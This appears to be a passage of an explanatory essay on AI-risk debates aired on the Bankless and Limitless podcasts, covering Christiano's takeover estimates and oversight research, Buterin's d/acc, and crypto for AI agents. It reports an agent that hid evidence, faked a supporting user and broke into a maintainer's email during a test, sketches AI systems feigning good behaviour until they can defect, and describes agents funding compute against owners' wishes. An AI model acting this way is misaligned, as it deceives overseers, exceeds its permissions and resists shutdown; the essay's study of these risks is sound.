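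These two numbers confused people, and later that week Christiano separated them in a LessWrong post, *My views on "doom"*. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points from systems that humans build and the rest from systems that those AIs build later. He gave 11% to a takeover that kills most people. The figure near 50% was his 46% chance that humanity somehow ruins its future irreversibly within ten years of building powerful AI. It includes other disasters that rapid change might bring, such as wars with new weapons. He warned that the numbers were very rough and that he might give different ones on another day. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turned his figures into diagrams.

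Hoffman's article about the episode used only the 10–20% estimate. He called those odds "low(ish)" but said there was a lot to lose, described alignment as a Moloch trap, and told readers to spread the word. He summed up Hanson's view as possible but not probable, which is right about foom but leaves out everything Hanson conceded about our descendants. Hoffman had been the calmer host after the Yudkowsky episode, so it is odd that he raised the alarm over a far less pessimistic guest. Perhaps he thought people could still act on a 10–20% risk. Meanwhile, the sales text for the episode's NFT, in Bankless' *AI Alignment Problem* (2023), described a "mission to calm our fears on AI".

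### AI everywhere before it turns on us

Yudkowsky described a takeover that begins in secret, with one AI that has become more capable than everyone else. Christiano thought that if AI killed us, it would most likely be after we had "deployed a lot of A.I. everywhere", and that if all those systems tried to kill us, they would succeed.

He had explained how this might happen in an earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (2019). In that scenario, companies and governments increasingly hand over work to AI because it does the work well. Training favours systems that score well, and a system that seeks power also has a reason to score well while people can still replace it. Everything appears to go smoothly until a shock, such as a war or a large accident, causes a few systems to fail or defect. Other systems then have less to gain from behaving well, and people cannot switch them all off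 because they depend on AI for food, money and defence.

In this picture, smaller failures should come first and could serve as warnings. It also shows a weakness in Hanson's hope for a world of many AIs. Rival AIs can keep each other in check if they have different interests and faults, but a million copies of one model, or several models trained in much the same way, may all go wrong in the same situation.

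### Supervising work that people cannot check

The conversation then turned to remedies. Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023) lists chapters on scalable oversight, training AIs to be honest, looking inside neural networks and a pause. Christiano's other writings and interviews explain how he thought each might work.

Scalable oversight tries to address a flaw in RLHF. If people cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, their ratings will reward the second kind. Christiano described a way around this in a 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Developers begin with an AI weak enough for a person to check, and give that person several copies of it as assistants. If the task is to judge a large computer program, for example, one copy can look for security holes while another tests a single function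 and a third checks the first one's report. Together, they can judge harder work than the person could alone, so developers use their judgement to train a somewhat stronger AI. Copies of that AI become the next assistants, and the process repeats.

In a related method called debate, one AI attacks another's answer and a person decides which has the better case. Both methods partly answer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody can trust an AI to help with alignment. At each stage, people need to supervise only a system a little stronger than the assistants they already have. But small errors could build up over many rounds, and copies of one model may share blind spots. Some problems may also not divide into parts that anyone can check separately.

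Honesty would make all of this easier, but training an AI to be honest is harder than it sounds. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, gives the example of an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond after placing a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may know that the diamond is gone. Developers could train it to answer questions truthfully by rewarding correct answers whenever they know the truth. However, a system that reports what it knows would pass that training, and so would one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the people, and those are the cases where developers need an honest answer.

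Looking inside the network might tell the two apart. A network's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, so Christiano's group looked for a test that did not require anyone to understand them all. They wanted to learn what normally happens inside the AI when it reports that the diamond is safe, and to raise an alarm if it gives the same answer for an unusual internal reason. This would be very useful if it worked, but in 2023 it was a research programme, not a tool developers could use.

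Christiano was closer to Yudkowsky than to Hanson on pausing AI development. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, published that October, he wrote that a long, global and well-enforced pause would reduce the risk considerably if the world were united behind it. He was less sure about a pause that covered only Western companies, because work might move to places with looser rules and developers might use better hardware to catch up quickly once it ended.

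### Christiano's later warnings

Later in 2023, in *Preventing an AI Takeover*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano estimated a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere, a vast shell of solar collectors around the sun, and a 40% chance by 2040.

His estimates had changed sharply by November 2026, two months after he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, reported that he said in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quoted him as calling a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He defined a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth, with nobody able to stop them. He thought many people would probably die, but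 his definition does not require it.

The probability has also risen since 2023, when he put a takeover at 22% with no three-year deadline. The coin-flip estimate assumes that nobody slows down, and he hoped governments would make the true figure lower. On Patel's podcast a week later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year on the current path. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that one reason was the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

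Christiano also had a new example of what training for high scores can do. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Field, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid the evidence, set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and supported the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. Hanson had expected people to watch agents closely, and in this case they found out what happened, but only after the agent had attacked someone outside the test.

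Christiano now wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought would take months and possibly a year. Hanson worried in 2023 that a pause would give away America's lead, but Christiano argues that the same rivalry is a reason to pause, because a company that slows down for safety gains nothing if a thief can take its methods and race ahead. He told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view.

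Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Better grading should help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AIs will work out the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion. Adams put a similar idea to Yudkowsky in 2023, and Yudkowsky rejected it.

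## December 2023 to 2026: Vitalik Buterin, later AI debates and crypto for AI agents

Adams and Hoffman interviewed Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin for their 200th episode, on 11 December 2023. Bankless announced it to readers in *What Vitalik Thinks*. Two weeks earlier, Buterin had published *My techno-optimism*, an essay about which technologies people should speed up. He shared some of Yudkowsky's fear of superintelligence but wanted most technology to develop faster, and crypto enthusiasts could build some of what he proposed.

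### What Buterin wanted to speed up

Buterin was answering a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, as Roberts (2023) explained in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*. Andreessen wanted technology to advance with almost no restraint, a view close to what supporters online call effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Buterin agreed that delaying technology does great harm, but made an exception for AI. He argued that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas a superintelligence that turned against people might leave none. He also feared that people might survive but permanently lose control of their future.

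He called his alternative d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, here those that help people defend themselves more than they help anyone attack. In a later essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagined a new virus arriving in a city in 2042. Labs have its genetic sequence within a day, and pocket air testers get a software update to detect it. Hospitals can soon make a vaccine from public instructions. Filters already clean most indoor air, so the outbreak dies out without anyone ordering a lockdown when about 60% of people wear a mask near a detected virus and stay home if they test positive. His other examples include software that is harder to break into, and Community Notes, the system on X that lets users add corrections to misleading posts.

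Buterin thinks decentralization is easier when defending is easy, because small communities can then govern themselves, as in mountainous Switzerland. When attacking is easy, people live in constant danger or accept a strong ruler who promises to protect them. In a passage quoted by Unchained, he complained that both the accelerationists and the people most afraid of AI had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

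Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop large training runs indefinitely. Buterin doubts that a general slowdown of technology can last, because whoever cheats will get ahead. But he thinks the e/acc approach offers no good solution for a world where attack is easier than defence, even if many people have the technology.

### When defence is too slow

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said society could build all these defences if it had 50 years to prepare, but if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, society must also slow the dangerous work. Better air filters would help against a virus no matter who made it, but a superintelligence could look for a way to attack that nobody had defended against.

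Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered little more than vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. In *d/acc*, he proposed, as a first step, making people legally liable for harm they cause with AI. He wanted to put much of the liability on users, because they decide what the AI does, and some on the companies that build or supply it. He also suggested making owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give hospitals, laboratories and power companies a strong reason to improve their security.

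If liability was not enough, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. To keep running, every industrial AI chip would need a digital signature each week from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so nobody could shut down a rival's machines and keep its own running.

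This plan is a much stronger answer than air filters, but it is less decentralized. The chips need all three signatures, so any one of the bodies could stop nearly all large-scale AI. The plan also depends on having enough warning to use the switch, and Yudkowsky expected none. Buterin thought that militaries were the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and that governments would exempt them from safety rules. A military with its own chip factory could make chips without the switch.

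Before any such crisis, Buterin wanted developers to build AI tools that respond to people rather than highly autonomous agents. Developers have since moved toward building such agents, and by 2026 Bankless guests were explaining how the agents could have their own money.

### Is AI a normal technology?

By then most of the show's AI interviews had moved to Limitless, a podcast Hoffman announced in May 2025. Limitless lists Josh Kale and Adams as its hosts, though Adams told Bankless listeners he would occasionally guest-host with Hoffman and Kale. A September 2025 archived copy of his Limitless page credits him with four episodes, including one with the essayist Luke Drago on how AGI could make people economically useless.

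On 4 June 2025, Adams introduced a debate from the new feed to the Bankless audience. It was about whether AI was a tool that people could control, like electricity, or something closer to a new species, a question he said had been "keeping me up at night" since the Yudkowsky interview. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that AI was a controllable tool, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, argued that it was closer to a new species.

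Narayanan had made his case with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. He told the hosts that a new ability changes society only after companies turn it into products, users learn to work with it, and laws and business practices adapt, which he expected to take decades. He said most jobs are more like writing than chess. A faster computer plays better chess, but writing is limited mainly by what is known about the world and how persuasive any text can be. Speeding up one step also helps less than people expect, because the slowest remaining step sets the pace. For example, a hospital with a much faster surgeon still has to find beds and nurses.

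Kokotajlo agreed that adoption was slow in 2025. His scenario begins inside the AI companies, where AI first takes over coding and then the rest of the research, including building better AI. He defined superintelligence as an AI agent at least slightly better than the best humans at every important mental task. He said a million such agents would resemble an alien species whose population doubled every six months.

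He also explained how his group had estimated the speed of that research. If AIs do the work of human researchers 30 times faster, the company resembles an ordinary one sped up 30 times, but with only a thirtieth of the computing power for the same amount of work. Kokotajlo's group polled researchers on how much such a shortage would slow them down, combined the result with a second method, and lowered the answer to be cautious, arriving at about 25 times the human pace. For the figure to be so close to 30, either the shortage must slow the research very little or the AIs must also use computing power much better than people do.

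Kokotajlo based his estimate for the wider economy on how quickly American factories switched to making aircraft in the Second World War. He thought SpaceX already made progress about five times as fast as Boeing, and that superintelligences might beat the best human managers by a similar margin. At that speed, the change would take roughly a year.

Narayanan allowed one exception to his view of bottlenecks when he called AI research "a purely computational problem". Kokotajlo's scenario starts with AI research. Narayanan can still argue that hospitals and law firms will adopt the results slowly, but his argument gives less reason to doubt that AI research itself will speed up. The spread of AI-written code at the leading companies fits the first stage of Kokotajlo's scenario. Daily life has changed much less, but this does not favour either man's view, since both expected the economy of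 2027 to look much like that of 2025.

Adams asked about Narayanan's distinction between capability and power. People decide whether an AI may own property, run a factory or lobby a government, so in principle a very capable AI need not be powerful. Kokotajlo agreed with the principle but thought that companies with superintelligence would tell the government it must let the AI act freely or lose to China. Narayanan expected the public to resist and ordinary businesses to be careful. He gave the example of Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave out wrong information. Companies can learn from a mistake of that size, but Kokotajlo worried that AIs might become too useful to restrict before anyone had learned enough.

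Narayanan and Kokotajlo agreed more about what would happen if progress was fast. Narayanan said the world would be "in a bad place" if AI abilities sped up and research on controlling AI did not. Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic with another 15 years. His group, the AI Futures Project, later published *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Lawfare has since interviewed Kokotajlo about a plan to delay superintelligence.

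Adams did not choose a side. At the end he asked how informed and earnest people could disagree so much when the stakes were this high. Kokotajlo, who trained as a philosopher, replied that high stakes do not make people agree. Narayanan more helpfully pointed out that the two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI today, which researchers can measure.

### The race with China

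A week later, in Limitless' *U.S. vs China's Race to Superintelligence* (2025), Adams asked Jeremie and Edouard Harris whether America was winning. The brothers founded Gladstone AI, which advises on national security. Jeremie thought America would probably build AGI first, but that China would steal it at once. America had better chips but was short of electricity, while China had plenty of electricity but too few good chips. These advantages would matter little if a spy could copy the finished model.

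Edouard therefore argued that America must first secure its AI companies, then learn to control the systems they build, and then decide who gives those systems orders. He thought American checks and balances would help with the third problem. The brothers were writing security standards for data centres, so their first recommendation concerned their own work. That doesn't make it wrong, and Christiano has since treated theft as similarly important.

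When Adams asked whether this was really an arms race, Jeremie said that both countries were already behaving as if it were, so calling it one would do little harm. Narayanan had argued the opposite the week before, saying that each side races because it expects the other to. Kokotajlo admitted that this was his biggest worry about publishing *AI 2027*. In June 2026, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* questioned the comparison on the grounds that the two countries have different goals and strategies for AI.

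Jeremie also wanted America to answer Chinese cyberattacks with cyberattacks of its own. Adams replied that everybody loses in a shooting war, and asked if there was a happy ending in which rivals both competed and cooperated. The best Jeremie could offer was a treaty that each side could verify through monitoring built into AI chips. That monitoring is similar to Buterin's emergency switch.

Adams said in this episode that reports like *AI 2027* still felt like science fiction to him, even though he followed new technology for a living. He also described a superintelligence with its own ambitions as a possible third party in the contest. But he thought the future could be "incredible for the generations to come" if people avoided building one that destroyed them.

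### How an AI agent would pay for something

Bankless kept covering AI after the split, but mostly in relation to crypto. Several guests in 2026 argued that AI agents would become crypto's best customers. The investor Haseeb Qureshi made this argument in *Crypto was not made for humans* (2026). He thought crypto's awkward features had looked like faults only because people were the wrong users. A person may miss one wrong character in a long payment address, but software can check every character each time.

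Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to forecast ice-cream sales, and the agent needs a weather file that costs two cents. It could pay with a stablecoin, a token designed to stay worth one dollar:

1. The owner sends $5 in stablecoins to a wallet and gives the agent the key that controls it.
2. The agent requests the file. The seller's website replies with the price and an address for the payment.
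3. The agent checks the price against its instructions and signs the payment with its key.
4. The seller's software checks the signature, and the blockchain records the transfer.
5. The website releases the file, seconds after the request.

The crypto exchange Coinbase designed a protocol called x402 for transactions like this. Coinbase executive Sid Coelho-Prabhu discussed it on CoinDesk's *Blockchain’s Fannie Mae Moment, Bitcoin Treasury Shakeout & AI Agents That Pay*.

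The same purchase through a bank needs more preparation. The owner opens an account, proves who they are and gives the agent a card number. The seller needs an agreement with a card processor. If the processor charges 30 cents plus 2.9% for each sale, the fee on the file is about 15 times its price, so the seller will probably offer only a monthly subscription. But if someone tricks the agent, the bank can cancel the card and often recover the money. A blockchain payment is normally final, although a thief could take only $5 here.

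Cointree's *Are AI Agents Made For Crypto?* (2026) repeats a popular summary of the argument, "Agents can't open a bank account." That is true, but an agent can use its owner's account, and a card with a low spending limit is enough for many purchases. Crypto's advantage is clearest for tiny payments between strangers, especially across borders. In Fortune, Roberts (2026) expected agents to use both systems for now and noted that crypto companies and Visa were increasingly working together.

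The people making this case have a financial interest in it. Qureshi is managing partner of Dragonfly, a crypto investment firm. Bankless's hosts have a venture fund, and its writers disclose crypto holdings. Limitless refers its listeners to the same investment disclosures. The hosts interrupted the Kokotajlo–Narayanan debate with an advert for a crypto identity service marketed as a way to keep out AI bots. Their conflict of interest is greater here than it was with Yudkowsky, because he was not predicting more demand for anything they owned.

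Giving AI agents crypto wallets also creates a safety risk. Narayanan told Adams that if people let AIs run factories and own wealth, "we've already lost". A $5 wallet gives an agent far less power than that, and the shop owner can stop refilling it. But an agent that earns its own income and holds the only key could keep paying for computing power after its owner wanted it to stop. Adams had raised a similar worry with Yudkowsky in 2023. Hanson hoped that AIs would respect human property if they relied on the same laws as people, but a blockchain lets whoever holds the key control the funds, even if they stole it.

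### Checking the work

Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, came on Bankless in March 2026 to discuss a different use for crypto. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling faster than the cost of checking the result. Companies will therefore be tempted to use work that nobody has checked. At worst, they create what the paper calls a "Hollow Economy", which produces a lot of output that looks useful but isn't. This is close to the problem Christiano hoped to solve with scalable oversight.

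The shortage of checkers could also get worse. According to Bankless, Catalini expects companies to automate entry-level jobs first, even though beginners become experts by doing those jobs. He calls this the "missing junior loop". Experts may also train their own replacements, because an AI can learn from their corrections.

In a16z crypto's *AI just gave you superpowers*, Catalini suggests that crypto could help with identity and provenance, meaning who made something and where it came from. That would be useful when anyone can generate a convincing fake, but checking whether the content is accurate is harder. In the ice-cream example, a signature could prove which weather service sold the file and the blockchain could prove that the agent paid for it, but neither would show that the temperatures were right.

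### AI that breaks into crypto programs

Computers can check some kinds of work. Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, are a good example. A mistake in the rules can let a stranger take the money, and a computer can check whether a theft succeeded because it leaves an obvious record. *EVMbench* (Yukseloglu, 2026) put the amount held in publicly readable contracts at over $100 billion.

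Alpin Yukseloglu, a partner at the crypto investment firm Paradigm, had worked with OpenAI to measure how well AI agents find such mistakes, repair them and use them to steal. They used 117 serious flaws, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). In the theft test, the agent attacked contracts in a safe copy of a blockchain and passed if it drained the money. This avoided a common problem with automated security checks, which may report 50 flaws when only one is real.

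The title of his interview, Bankless' *AI Now Finds 70% of Smart Contract Exploits* (2026), exaggerated the result. The 70% was the best score for stealing, based on only 24 flaws. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* gives the best scores as 72.2% for stealing, 45.6% for finding flaws and 41.5% for repairing them. Adams asked whether the best model was about 70% as good as all human auditors, and Yukseloglu replied, "Something like that", before warning that some very costly flaws are easy to find. The scores date from February 2026 and are probably well out of date, since the best had risen from under 20% to over 70% in the previous six months or so.

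Yukseloglu thought small, obscure contracts were in the most danger. Until now, a skilled thief had little reason to spend days attacking a contract that held $1,000. Hoffman guessed that AI might do it for $10 to $50. Both men expected the contracts that survived to be much safer, since defenders can run the same models. Adams imagined a future in which the safest assets were gold and whatever money was still on a blockchain after every AI had tried to steal it.

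Surviving today's models is weak evidence about the next ones. Adams raised this problem himself when he asked what would happen if a superintelligence invented mathematics that broke the underlying cryptography. Yukseloglu replied that defenders would have such models too, and that even a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics. The second point does not help much, because no law of physics protects this cryptography. It depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, which nobody has proved.

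Adams then told Yukseloglu on 5 March 2026 that he had been "staring into the abyss of the singularity and trying to stay sane". The singularity is the point at which AI advances too fast for people to foresee what comes next. Adams said he sometimes felt himself "go a little insane" and asked how Yukseloglu coped. Yukseloglu advised him to spend less time imagining the far future and more time building things. When Paradigm suspected that agents would soon be able to rob smart contracts, it went to OpenAI and helped measure the danger. Adams wondered how much of this confidence was blind faith, and what someone who felt frozen should do. Yukseloglu advised getting involved and learning by experiment, which is easier for an investor who can work with OpenAI than for most listeners.
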